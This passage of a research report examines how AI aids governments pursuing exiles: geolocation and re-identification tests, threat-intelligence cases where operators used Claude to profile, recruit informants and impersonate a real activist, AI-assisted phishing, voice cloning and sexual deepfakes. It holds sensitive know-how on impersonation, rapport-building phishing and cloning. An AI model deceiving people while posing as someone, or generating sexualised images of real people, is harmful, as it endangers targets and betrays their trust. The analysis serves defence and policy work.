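*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a more elaborate defence called AURA. It uses a model with web search to find which details identify a particular person, then rewrites only those passages in more general terms. The researchers tested it on 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had already identified. After AURA's most protective rewriting, three attacking models identified between 0 and 7 of the 53, compared with 26 to 40 after standard masking. AURA's main versions kept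 72 to 76 percent of the information the researchers tracked, while masking kept about 96 percent. AURA offers no formal guarantee, and a stronger model might identify people these three could not.

A human rights group could use such a system on testimony before publishing it. The system is much less helpful to an activist if other people have already copied their old posts. Rewriting also does not always work. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined whether an AI company could identify who had written anonymous prompts, and found that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect on the company's success.

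Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms could make bulk collection harder by limiting how much user data anyone can download. They doubt that AI developers can block the remaining steps, because each one looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

### Locating people from photographs and posts

A government that knows who an exile is may still not know where they live. Anthropic tested whether models could work out where a photograph was taken, using 6,000 public images from the photo site Flickr. The models had no search tools and could not see location tags or other metadata. Anthropic compared their results with published results from competitive players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from Google Street View.

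| Model or player group | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

The Champion Division is the top 0.01 percent of players. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around and move through the scene, while each model got a single still image. Anthropic had removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The results were similar for photographs newer than the models' training data, so the models were probably not just remembering the images.

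A median error of 37 km means that half of the guesses were closer than that, which is usually enough to identify the metropolitan area but not a home. The share of guesses within 1 km is more worrying for an exile. Kimi K3's median error was ten times that of Mythos Preview, yet it placed one photograph in six within a kilometre. The operator could not tell from a single guess whether it was one of the close ones, but several photographs placed in the same district would be much stronger evidence.

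Anthropic tested how well models could estimate where people lived from their written posts, using geotagged tweets from 2010. The models received one week of posts from each of 1,697 users, without names or handles, and could search the web within limits. Anthropic defined a user's home as the centre of the place from which the person tweeted most. Median errors ranged from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 at 26.4 km. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave an error of 727 km. Accuracy varied much less between models than it did on photographs, which suggests that the ability to locate people from written posts is now common.

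At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8 percent, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something explicit, such as a university hall, a named venue or a street. Another 17 had revealed their location indirectly, through dialect, slang, local television, transport lines or sports teams. Anthropic regards the other 23 as mostly lucky guesses, so at least one model located about 7 percent of users from real clues. That figure combines the results of all six models, and any single model would have located fewer.

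People may reveal different things today than they did on Twitter in 2010, and an exile in hiding would presumably reveal less. In the test, Anthropic blocked searches that contained a user's pseudonym or copied a run of words from a post, and it did not let the models build up a file on anyone over several rounds. It expects the models would do better without these limits. Although their task was only to find a user's home, the models regularly tried to identify users to locate them. After one user mourned a grandmother and gave her surname, two models searched genealogy or surname records. They found the family's metropolitan area but missed the user's home by 87 to 95 km.

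Both Anthropic and Moonshot have released newer models since September, so these scores do not describe the best systems available in December 2026.

### Profiling people on an existing list

An Iran-linked actor has already automated part of this work. In a case that Anthropic labels GTG-30004, the actor used Claude to build and run a system that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, some of them American. The targets included government and non-governmental figures in Israel and people connected with Jewish diaspora organisations. The actor started from an existing list of targets, and the system added information about each person from public sources.

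In the part of the case that Anthropic describes, Claude reduced the work of profiling each person but did not choose whom to pursue. Less work per person can make it practical to turn a long list of names into hundreds of dossiers. Anthropic says the actor collected and analysed public data faster with Claude, but gives no figures for the time saved or the accuracy of the profiles. The actor also used Claude separately to disguise malware. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the profiles or the malware against the people on the list.

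Most of these people are not Iranian exiles, so the case falls outside the narrower definitions of transnational repression. The method would work just as well on a list of Iranian journalists in London. Another Iranian operation came closer to that use. A unit had Claude analyse tweets and drew from them the names of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

### Recognising faces at protests

Exiles who never post under their own names may still be identifiable from images of public protests. On 22 March 2025, Belarusians held rallies in Poland, Lithuania, Britain, the United States and Canada for Freedom Day, the anniversary of the country's 1918 declaration of independence. Belarus's Investigative Committee, which handles criminal cases, identified at least 207 participants, reportedly from photographs and video. By August the number had reportedly risen to at least 467, according to the EUAA,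 the European Union's asylum agency. Security forces interrogated participants' relatives in Minsk and elsewhere and raided their homes. The participants face up to seven years in prison on a charge of aiding extremist activity, and courts can try them in their absence.

Belarus has software that could identify people from footage. The Foreign Policy Centre, a British think tank, writes that the authorities have used Kipod, a video analysis system with face recognition, since 2020, allegedly to identify that year's protesters. The EUAA reports that by March 2025 the interior ministry counted 60,000 cameras in the country that could recognise faces and number plates. It is less clear whether software identified the people at the rallies abroad, because the EUAA's account of those rallies mentions only the footage. Informants may have identified many of them. Some Belarusians abroad reportedly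 film protests and send the recordings to the police, and Telegram channels close to the state have asked readers to name people in pictures of the 2020 protests.

In March 2026 Belarus's Investigative Committee threatened to identify Freedom Day marchers abroad despite "glasses, masks, caps", according to Nasha Niva's *The IC again intimidates Belarusians abroad over Freedom Day participation* (2026). Such a threat can deter people from marching whether or not the software can identify them. The risk of being identified is better documented for exiles who return to Belarus. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the authorities used pictures of the 2020 protesters for face recognition at the border, and that many travellers did not know they were in the database.

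Some Tibetan exiles live in Nepal, where an Associated Press investigation, carried by Religion News Service, found Chinese-built cameras in the capital, Kathmandu. The cameras have face recognition and AI tracking that can pick one face out of a festival crowd, and operators can send alerts straight to police radios. "Now you can only be Tibetan in private," a Tibetan café owner told the reporters.

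In Newsday's version of the investigation, Tibetan protesters in Nepal described police arriving hours before a gathering and asking about plans they should not have known about. Cameras alone cannot explain how the police knew, and the information might equally have come from informers or phones. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB adds in its summary of the investigation that police have detained suspected protesters ahead of sensitive anniversaries. The number of Tibetan refugees in Nepal, once in the tens of thousands, has fallen by half or more. Officials of the Tibetan government in exile attribute the decline to the monitoring, as well as to sealed borders and Nepal's closer relations with China.

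## Approaching exiles under a false identity

Public information may reveal who an exile is and roughly where they live, but not what is in their inbox or what their friends are planning. To learn that, a government needs someone to give it access or information. An operator can trick the target into giving up access to an account, which is called phishing, or spear phishing when the message is tailored to one person. The operator can also recruit an informant among people the target trusts. Either way, the operator has to choose a person, adopt an identity that person will believe, keep a conversation going and eventually ask for something.

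Governments recruited informants among exiles long before language models existed. The Citizen Lab describes how Iran's intelligence agencies pressure citizens and dual nationals who visit the country. In 2020 the Revolutionary Guard arrested Behdad Esfahbod, a software engineer from Canada who was seeing family in Tehran, to force him to spy on Iranian technology activists abroad. An online approach can also reach exiles who never go back, but the operator has to write like a plausible acquaintance in the target's language, sometimes for weeks.

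### Recruiting informants in Syria

Anthropic calls GTG-14010, the China-linked operation against Uyghurs in Syria, the most "operationally mature" of its surveillance cases. The operator worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic. Some of the targets were ethnic Uyghurs who had recently joined Syria's new army, in units that China designates as terrorist. The operator looked for people in Syria who might have access to those units and tried to recruit them, sometimes by offering money for reports on the units.

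The operator used Claude to help choose whom to approach, giving it messages collected from WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese and profiled people who might be receptive because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause. It also scored candidates by how approachable they seemed. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that nobody can use those relatives as leverage without help from China's domestic security services.

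Claude then helped plan a multi-day recruitment effort and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic dialect. When a target replied, Claude translated the answer in real time and advised the operator how to continue. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking "expert" consultant who checked the messages for dialect, military terminology and their likely effect on the target. Finally, Claude formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer, the intelligence officer who runs an informant.

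The "expert" check is weak because the same model wrote and judged the messages. Claude might well have approved a phrase of its own that no Syrian would use, and the operator could not have noticed. Anthropic calls the outreach credible but does not report that a native speaker assessed it or that anyone agreed to inform. The evidence is firmer that a person who knew no Arabic could carry on these conversations without an interpreter.

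Claude refused several requests, including requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. The recruitment went ahead anyway, because Claude did the profiling, drafting and translation.

Many governments would spy on an armed group they considered a threat, so part of this case looks more like ordinary espionage than the silencing of critics. But the operator contacted people because they might have access to the units, and such people were not necessarily fighters. The same operator also located Uyghur businesses in Syria, kept journalists in the Uyghur diaspora under surveillance and planned a campaign against the staff of one outlet, the Uyghur Post.

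Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security body itself. The operator's other work, which included bids and brochures offering surveillance platforms to government clients, fits that assessment.

### Writing as a real activist

Anthropic does not describe the identity that the operator adopted in Syria. In GTG-84006, the operators took the identity of a real activist. Anthropic links this network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the network's operators worked for the council's media outlets. Anthropic thinks the leadership probably directed the work but could not verify how much control it had.

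The operators had a shared AI agent clone the activist's personal Telegram account and told the agent, in Persian, that it was now the activist. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The network analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

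The MEK is not a government, and many of the people it deceived were inside Iran, so this was not transnational repression. But a security service could copy the method by using any prolific exile's public posts to impersonate them. The exile's contacts would recognise the name and writing style, so they would have little reason to suspect that they were telling their political views to the police. An exile approached this way can usually expose the impostor by phoning the real person, although voice cloning may make a call less reliable.

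If there is no suitable person to impersonate, an operator can use a synthetic persona, an invented online identity whose profile and posts are wholly or partly generated by AI. The 255 synthetic accounts in the S2T case were probably a stock of such personas. An invented persona avoids the risk of an impersonated person finding out, but the operator must build trust from nothing.

### Phishing campaigns with evidence of AI use

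Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a reply. APT42 also used Gemini to translate and to explain unfamiliar phrases. Google calls the wider technique "rapport-building phishing," in which the attacker uses a model to sustain a believable conversation and sends the malicious link or file only once the target trusts the sender. Google does not identify APT42's targets in this case as exiles, and it saw no state-backed group achieve a breakthrough with AI.

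The evidence that AI-assisted phishers have targeted exile groups is stronger for China, but it depends on combining three investigations. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their targets included organisations associated with what Beijing calls the "five poisons": Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong, supporters of Taiwanese independence and democracy activists. The users typically asked for a short, polite email from someone posing as an academic, an industry figure or a conference organiser, then adjusted the tone and wording to suit the region. They often left in implausible contact details.

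The same users looked into using DeepSeek to draw up lists of targets from web pages and write something that would interest each one. OpenAI could not confirm that they did so. It judged that ChatGPT made their existing work somewhat faster and more fluent but gave them no new offensive capability.

OpenAI could see the drafts, while the security firm Volexity saw emails arriving from a group it calls UTA0388, which it tracked between June and August 2025. OpenAI found that the ChatGPT accounts overlapped with this group, and at least one address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing emails. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, the group sent up to 26 emails in three days, invented research institutions and sometimes mixed English, Mandarin and German in a single message. Volexity concluded that the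 group had used language models, though no single piece of evidence proved it. The firm could not say whether the emails had worked.

The Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales*, published in April 2026, reports that the World Uyghur Congress and a Tibetan activist both received emails from "Amelia Chavez", a supposed human rights researcher who does not appear to exist. A link disguised as an attached report led to malware. Volexity had seen emails from the same address, and the code that OpenAI's users were working on overlapped with this malware. The people who attacked these exile groups therefore probably also used ChatGPT for phishing, but no one has shown that ChatGPT wrote the Chavez emails.

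Other approaches exploited exiles' trust in journalists. In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published *China Targets*, an investigation into Beijing's pursuit of its critics abroad. Attackers soon began posing as ICIJ reporters. An employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project received an interview request on Signal and asked the sender to email them to verify their identity. The attackers sent the email, then sent a Signal message with a link to "interview questions" that led to a password-stealing page.

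In Taiwan, someone posing as the well-known journalist Yi-Shan Chen contacted Kuochun Hung, chief operating officer of the media outlet Watchout. Hung told ICIJ that the questions were too basic for a senior reporter and that most messages came during office hours. The impostor later sent him a link ending in "source=chatgpt.com", which suggests they had used ChatGPT for research but does not show who wrote the messages. The impostor also offered Hung a new Samsung phone, which never arrived. At least five people in Taiwan heard from the false Chen.

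ICIJ's reporters were also targets. In June 2025 Scilla Alecci, who coordinated *China Targets*, received an email from someone claiming to be Bai Bin, a court assistant who had fled to Japan with evidence of corruption. Chinese media had reported on a real man of that name two weeks earlier. Three days before the email, an X account in his name had posted his story with photographs and replied to commenters. The Citizen Lab thinks the attackers probably ran the account. The email linked to a genuine Google page where Alecci could authorise an app. Authorising it would have given the attackers lasting access to her mailbox without her password.

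Alecci thought that some phrases sounded AI-generated and noticed sentences ending in dashes. These are weak signs, since people write like that too. The name on the email account belonged to a former American diplomat, not to Bai. Researchers attribute similar mismatches in other attacks to automation, but ordinary bulk-mailing software can also put the wrong name on an email. The Citizen Lab attributes this one to poor management of the personas. When Alecci hesitated, the attackers waited almost a month, then sent the same kind of link again. The Citizen Lab has high confidence that the attackers are affiliated with the Chinese government and medium confidence that they are commercial contractors.

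AI can also help develop the software used in an approach. HarfangLab's *RedKitten* describes an "AI-accelerated" malware campaign in January 2026 that probably targeted organisations and individuals documenting abuses in Iran, though not exiles in particular.

### Phishing campaigns without evidence of AI use

Many attacks on exiles show no sign of AI, though outsiders can seldom rule it out. Operators in these campaigns can achieve a lot with someone else's name and a fake login page.

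The group behind the false Chen, which the Citizen Lab calls GLITTER CARP, used more than 100 web domains over nine months. In April 2025 it approached Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, on WhatsApp, posing as a well-known Uyghur film director. An email then invited him to preview a documentary. Tohti checked that the distributor named in the link was a real company and clicked it, but closed the page when it asked for his Google password. He later received a fake Google security alert in traditional Chinese characters, which he does not read. A World Uyghur Congress leader received an invitation from a supposed member of a regional parliament in Europe. Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist in Britain, received at least 13 phishing emails in a month.

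In March 2025, attackers sent senior members of the World Uyghur Congress a copy of an open-source word processor with spyware hidden inside. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uyghur Diaspora Group Targeted with Remote Surveillance Malware* reports that the members learned of the attack from Google's warnings about government-backed hacking.

In January 2026, during a deadly crackdown on protests in Iran, critics of the government abroad received WhatsApp messages inviting them to online meetings. Anyone who scanned the code on the meeting page gave the attacker full access to their WhatsApp account. The page also asked for permission to use the phone's camera, microphone and location. The Jerusalem Post reported that in the same period, people posing as peace activists and as staff of the Israeli broadcaster ILTV were contacting activists and journalists.

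It is uncertain who ran the WhatsApp campaign. Nariman Gharib, an Iranian activist in Britain who investigates state hacking, blames the intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guard (Shehadi, 2026, *Iran phishing campaign targets critics abroad despite internet shutdown*). The Hacker News (2026) says neither the attacker nor the motive is known. The wider pattern of attacks on Iranians abroad is clearer. Filterwatch (2026), which follows digital repression in Iran, found that nearly 30 percent of the cases it recorded in the second half of 2025 involved diaspora activists and other targets outside the country. Britain, home to many Persian-language media outlets, had the most such cases.

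A Russian phishing campaign in the autumn of 2026 illustrates that good writing matters little when the sender seems familiar. Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists* (2026) reports that the investigative journalist Christo Grozev received a Signal message that appeared to come from a German colleague he had not heard from in years. The English contained several typically Russian expressions, which a current language model would seldom produce. A link in the message led to a fake Telegram login page.

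A French member of parliament, Éric Bothorel, received a similar link from an acquaintance whose account the hackers had taken over. They also broke into the account of the head of a cybersecurity company, and they are believed to have found some of their other targets in victims' contact lists. Sources in European security agencies attributed the campaign to a group that American authorities link to Russia's security service, the FSB. The known targets were mostly European journalists, not Russian exiles, but the same group could use a hacked exile's contact list to reach others in the diaspora.

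### What experiments show about AI-written approaches

The experiment that most closely resembles the slow recruitment of an exile comes from research on fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages over seven days with two partners, one a human and the other an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed a trust-building plan taken from scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

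*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that 46 percent of volunteers did as the AI agent asked, compared with 18 percent for the human partners. In a group of 22, that is about ten people against four. The agent and the human partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so the agent may have had an easier request. The human partners had received six hours of training and had never worked as scammers. The result makes it plausible that a model can win a stranger's trust as well as an amateur can, but it does not show how a model compares with a trained intelligence officer.

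The researchers also interviewed 34 people who had worked inside scam operations since mid-2024. All had used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, partly because trafficked workers still cost less than a model. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the victim's money. The suspected handover to a case officer in GTG-14010 resembles this division of labour. A security service has even less reason than a scam syndicate to leave the last step to a model, since a single good informant may be worth weeks of an officer's time.

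For single phishing emails, it is less clear how AI compares with human writers. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California, some of whom clicked. It tested no emails written by people, so it could not show whether AI had made the messages more effective. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with 35 real spear-phishing emails, but it measured how suspicious they seemed to participants, not how many people clicked, because attacking real targets would have raised serious ethical concerns.

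The benefit of knowing about the target is easier to measure. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear-phishing messages and said they would open the link in 36.9 percent of cases, though people may behave differently with their own inbox. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most personalised of four versions scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personalised. A detailed dossier would therefore probably make a phishing message somewhat more convincing, but the average score for all the messages was 60.2, so a fairly generic message may already be good enough.

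## Cloned voices and fabricated images

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. If an impostor can use it, phoning the supposed sender of a suspicious message is a less reliable way to check that the message is real. Image generators let an attacker make a compromising picture of someone who never posed for one. Attackers have used fabricated sexual images against several critics of the Chinese government abroad, but clear cases of voice cloning are much rarer.

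### How cloning and image generation work

A conventional voice-cloning system works in three steps:

1. A speaker encoder reduces a recording to an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Developers train the encoder so that two recordings of one person give similar lists, whatever the person is saying.
2. A speech generator takes a text and the embedding and works out how the text would sound in that voice.
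3. Another program, a vocoder, turns the result into audible sound.

Some newer systems merge these steps. VALL-E, which *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) lists among recent models, works much like a language model. It treats a short recording as the start of a sequence and predicts how the same voice would continue with new text. Voice conversion starts from a person's speech instead of text and changes the voice while keeping the words and timing, so it suits live conversation.

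Consumer services can make a convincing clone of a voice from less than a minute of audio, according to CryptoSlate's *AI deepfake perfectly clones ex-Binance CEO CZ’s voice, reigniting fraud fears*. Prominent exiles have often given hours of interviews. Their relatives usually have not, but a security service in the home country can record the relatives' phone calls. Language may be a bigger obstacle than obtaining recordings, because a clone of a Uyghur grandmother's voice is of little use unless the generator can produce Uyghur speech.

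Most image generators turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by text, a photograph or both. A "nudify" app starts from a real photograph, keeps the face and invents a naked body. The user needs no skill. An ordinary portrait is enough, and the app returns the fake within seconds, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). Video generators must also keep the person looking the same from one frame to the next. Some tools alter only part of existing footage, such as the mouth, to match a new soundtrack.

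### Whether listeners and detectors notice

Researchers usually test listeners by playing short clips and asking whether each one is genuine. Guessing would give 50 percent if half the clips were fake. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) report these results:

| Listeners | Task | Correct |
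|---|---|---|
| 529 English and Mandarin speakers | Tell fake from genuine clips | 73% |
| More than 1,200 people | The same, with clips from three research collections | 73% |
| 472 people in a 2021 study | The same, with 13 older kinds of fake | 72.8% |
| Participants in a 2026 study | Recognise newer fakes as fake | 71.2% |
| The same participants | Recognise genuine clips as genuine | 64.1% |
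| Listeners to clones of more than 200 speakers | Say whether a voice was AI-generated | about 60% |
| People who knew a certain professor | Recognise a clone of the professor's voice | 37% |

A meta-analysis of 56 papers put average accuracy on audio at 62 percent. As *The Voiceprint Fallacy* points out, that figure rests on only eight estimates and has a wide margin of error.

The two lowest results in the table are the most relevant to impersonation because they come from clones of particular people, and an impostor needs to sound like someone the exile knows. In the study with more than 200 speakers, listeners also judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time.

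*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most experiments on recognizing AI-generated voices use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without context. But a daughter on the phone to her mother can ask about something only the family knows. Hearing her own language may also help her, since native listeners did better than non-native ones in a study that *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes. Older participants were easier to fool, and experience with information technology did not help.

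Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 percent in 2021 to 64.1 percent in 2026, which matters as much as the failure to spot fakes. Suppose an exile receives 1,000 calls and ten of them use a cloned voice. At the 2026 rates, the exile would catch seven of the ten and wrongly suspect about 355 of the 990 genuine callers. A person this suspicious might hang up on a relative who really was in trouble. The same distrust helps a government dismiss an authentic recording of abuse as AI-generated.

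Software does better. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* was right 94.5 percent of the time, close to the 95.5 percent its 2021 counterpart achieved. If the 94.5 percent rate held for both fake and genuine calls, the detector would catch nine of the ten clones and raise 54 false alarms.

Cloned voices are harder to detect in calls to exiles than in research clips. Phone networks and messaging apps compress speech, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors use. Detectors also tend to be weaker on languages and cloning systems that were missing from their training data, and there is far less recorded Uyghur or Tibetan to train on than English. Checking by ear does not fully make up for this, because people and detectors tend to fail on the same kinds of fake, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*.

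### Cloned voices in the documented cases

The best-attributed case of fabricated speech comes from Canada. RRM Canada, the foreign ministry unit that monitors foreign information manipulation, describes it in *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’*. Spamouflage is a long-running network of fake accounts that spreads pro-Beijing messages, and Meta has linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. From August 2024, the network posted deepfake videos of a Chinese-speaking commentator in Canada appearing to accuse Canadian politicians of corruption and sexual scandals. The videos were posted as replies to the accounts of those politicians, government departments and media outlets.

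The unit believes one aim was to provoke the Canadian authorities into investigating the commentator. It concluded from obvious distortions in sound and picture that the videos were wholly or partly AI-generated, and it has high confidence that China was responsible. It does not say how closely the voice resembled the commentator's.

On 26 July 2025, a Facebook page published a fake video call in which three exiled Hong Kong activists seemed to worry that Britain might extradite them to China, a fear already common among Hongkongers in Britain. The Strategist's *Tailored psychological warfare* reports that 22 accounts shared the video to 17 Facebook groups within two hours. The synthetic voices sounded unnatural, the lips did not match the words, and few people outside pro-Beijing circles noticed it. According to the article, the Chinese government or a group serving it presumably made the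 video, but the operation lacked several of the usual signs of a Chinese campaign.

A fake recording that spread on TikTok in early 2024 supposedly captured the mother of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who had just died in prison, addressing his widow, Yulia Navalnaya, who lives abroad. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2024) reports a metallic tone and distortions in the audio, and all five audio detectors the fact-checkers tried classified the voice as AI-generated. These findings do not establish who made the recording or whether a state was involved.

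The Iranian case that Anthropic reported in September 2026 is more closely connected to a security service. Two surveillance units, which Anthropic links with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies, were using Claude to build and run their systems. A separate actor at the same location as one of the units used Claude's custom skills (reusable sets of instructions) to set up what Anthropic calls a "voice-cloning propaganda factory". The actor cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared narratives for the succession to the Supreme Leader.

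Claude works with text and code, so other software presumably generated the sound. Anthropic does not name the writers, say whether they live in Iran or abroad, or report that anyone heard the recordings. Anthropic's confidence about the two units does not necessarily extend to the separate actor. The case is good evidence that somebody close to Iran's security apparatus could clone known writers' voices for propaganda, but it is not a documented attack on exiles.

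All these fakes were public or intended as propaganda. There still appears to be no well-documented case of a government using a cloned voice in a private call to an exile or an exile's relative. Harrison and Wisniak warn that deepfakes could be used to impersonate family members or fake an activist's confession.

In June 2025, during Israel's attacks on Iran, some Iranians abroad who phoned their families heard a robotic voice instead. One British-Iranian woman, calling her mother in Tehran, reached a voice that introduced itself as "Alyssia" and asked in imperfect English who was calling, according to Arab News' *A woman tried to call her mom in Iran* (2025). The Independent reported that another caller heard a string of platitudes about life's surprises and that some got only a ringing tone. The voice was generic, so nobody had cloned the mothers' voices. But the callers had dialled their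 families' own numbers, so calling back on a known number is not a complete defence if someone can interfere with the line.

Criminals already make the kind of call that exiles fear, in which AI imitates a relative's voice. In *China phone crooks use AI-cloning for scam*, Lu reports that police in the Chinese province of Hubei described an elderly woman who was fooled by an imitation of her grandson. The gangs first make nuisance calls to record a voice they can copy. A security service could do the same, so a technical barrier probably doesn't explain the lack of public cases. Services may find it simpler to have police stand beside a real relative during the call. Cases may also go unnoticed, because a person who believes a cloned voice has no reason to report it, and a company whose model only wrote the script would not hear the call.

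### Fabricated sexual images of exiles

The Canadian campaign also includes the best-supported case of AI-generated sexual images. On 18 September 2024 a second commentator reported being the subject of explicit deepfake photographs posted by bot-like X accounts. A website then published the commentator's phone number, birth date and passport number. RRM Canada calls the deepfakes Spamouflage's first known use of such images against someone in Canada. It does not name the commentator, but The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing's Secret Police. Now Its AI Porn Deepfakes Smear Her* identifies Yao Zhang, an accountant turned influencer in Quebec, as a target of explicit deepfakes that the Canadian government attributed to Spamouflage.

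The campaign produced more than 5,000 posts, but hardly anyone engaged with them, and nearly all of those on X had 30 views or fewer. These numbers help measure the campaign's effect on the Canadian public, but they are a poor measure of its effect on the person in the pictures, who may suffer even if only a few relatives or colleagues see them.

Whoever targeted Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist in Britain, deliberately chose her former neighbours as the audience. In late 2025, letters posted from Macau, a Chinese territory near Hong Kong, arrived at homes in Maidenhead, where she had lived. They contained fake sexual images of her and an offer of sexual services. At least half a dozen of her former neighbours received letters, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, while The Fuller Project reports more than a dozen letters. In Australia, anonymous senders also distributed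 fake explicit images targeting Ted Hui, another exiled Hong Kong politician, and his family, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Police in the two countries could not trace the origin of the images.

Human Rights Watch calls the pictures deepfakes, while Lau told the BBC, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that they were "AI-generated or photo-shopped". No published analysis settles whether AI was used, so these cases establish only fabrication and sexual harassment. They also don't establish that the Chinese state sent the letters, although Lau and Hui are both on the Hong Kong police's list of wanted activists. In 2024, investigators did trace threatening and sexually suggestive posts about the 16-year-old daughter of Deng Yuwen, a critic in the United States, to China's security agencies, but Human Rights Watch does not describe those posts as AI-generated.

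Two cases from the spring of 2026 involve images that the targets' supporters describe as AI-generated. Apple Peiqing Ni, who founded the China Dissent Network in Britain, had posted about events commemorating the Tiananmen massacre. Bot accounts on X then tagged her in pictures portraying her as a promiscuous drug addict, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly survey by Human Rights in China.

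The other target, Laura Harth of Safeguard Defenders, helped expose China's unofficial police stations abroad. She works in Italy and has no national tie to China, so the attack on her is transnational repression under the European Parliament's wider definition but not under Freedom House's. Harth published the pornographic fakes herself and blamed Spamouflage. The Bureau writes that the attribution "is not in dispute among Western institutions". The institutions it cites have established who runs the network, but the link between the network and these images comes from Harth's own organisation. The German institute MERICS also treats the campaign as Beijing's work, according to IANS's *China broadens transnational repression, targets global digital rights movement* (2026).

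There is less evidence in the case of Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur activist in the United States. The claim of a deepfake video comes from *CFU Condemns Malicious AI Deepfake Smear Campaign* (2025), a press release by Campaign for Uyghurs, the group she directs. Harrison and Wisniak repeat the claim as an example of Chinese government activity, without independent evidence of who ordered the video or how it was made.

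### Why women are targets

Sexual smears against women exploit the prejudices of the people around them. Harrison and Wisniak observe that such campaigns shame women as wives, daughters or mothers. They describe a Yemeni activist in Belgium, one of the women the Citizen Lab interviewed, whose wedding photographs leaked after someone hacked her device. The photographs were real and showed her without a hijab. She was attacked online, as a man would hardly have been for showing his hair, and she began to censor herself and eventually cut back her advocacy.

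Her attackers needed access to a private device, but someone using a nudify app needs only a portrait, and almost every public activist has one online. The tactic is older than these apps. Human Rights Watch notes that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute was already describing the gendered harassment of Beijing's critics in 2022.

The tools are also aimed at women. EDMO cites an estimate that 98 percent of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99 percent of those depict women. It adds that many nudify apps do not work on pictures of men. In a survey of women in public life by researchers at City St George's, a university in London, 70 percent had experienced online violence in their work. Of these, 24 percent identified abuse that AI had generated or amplified, as did 28.2 percent of the human rights defenders and activists among them. The AI figures rely on the women's own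 judgement, and most people cannot reliably tell whether AI produced a picture. The survey was also not specific to exiles.

### Consent checks, watermarks and provenance labels

A voice-cloning service can require evidence that the speaker has consented. The weakest evidence is a ticked box saying that the user has permission. For stronger evidence, the service can ask the speaker to read out a random sentence and compare that voice with the recording. Services can also check each uploaded voice against a list of blocked voices, typically those of leading politicians and celebrities. A local Uyghur organiser is unlikely to be on these lists, and would have to give each company a voice sample to be added.

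Consent checks do not apply when a video's presenter is invented. Harrison and Wisniak, drawing on research by the analysis firm Graphika, recount that Spamouflage has circulated such videos, made with tools from the British company Synthesia.

Image services can refuse to undress real people, but even a large company's service can fail to do so. According to Hotline.ie's *How Online Harassment Shaped the Internet*, Grok, the AI system on X, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. An attacker who could use a mainstream service this way did not need specialist software.

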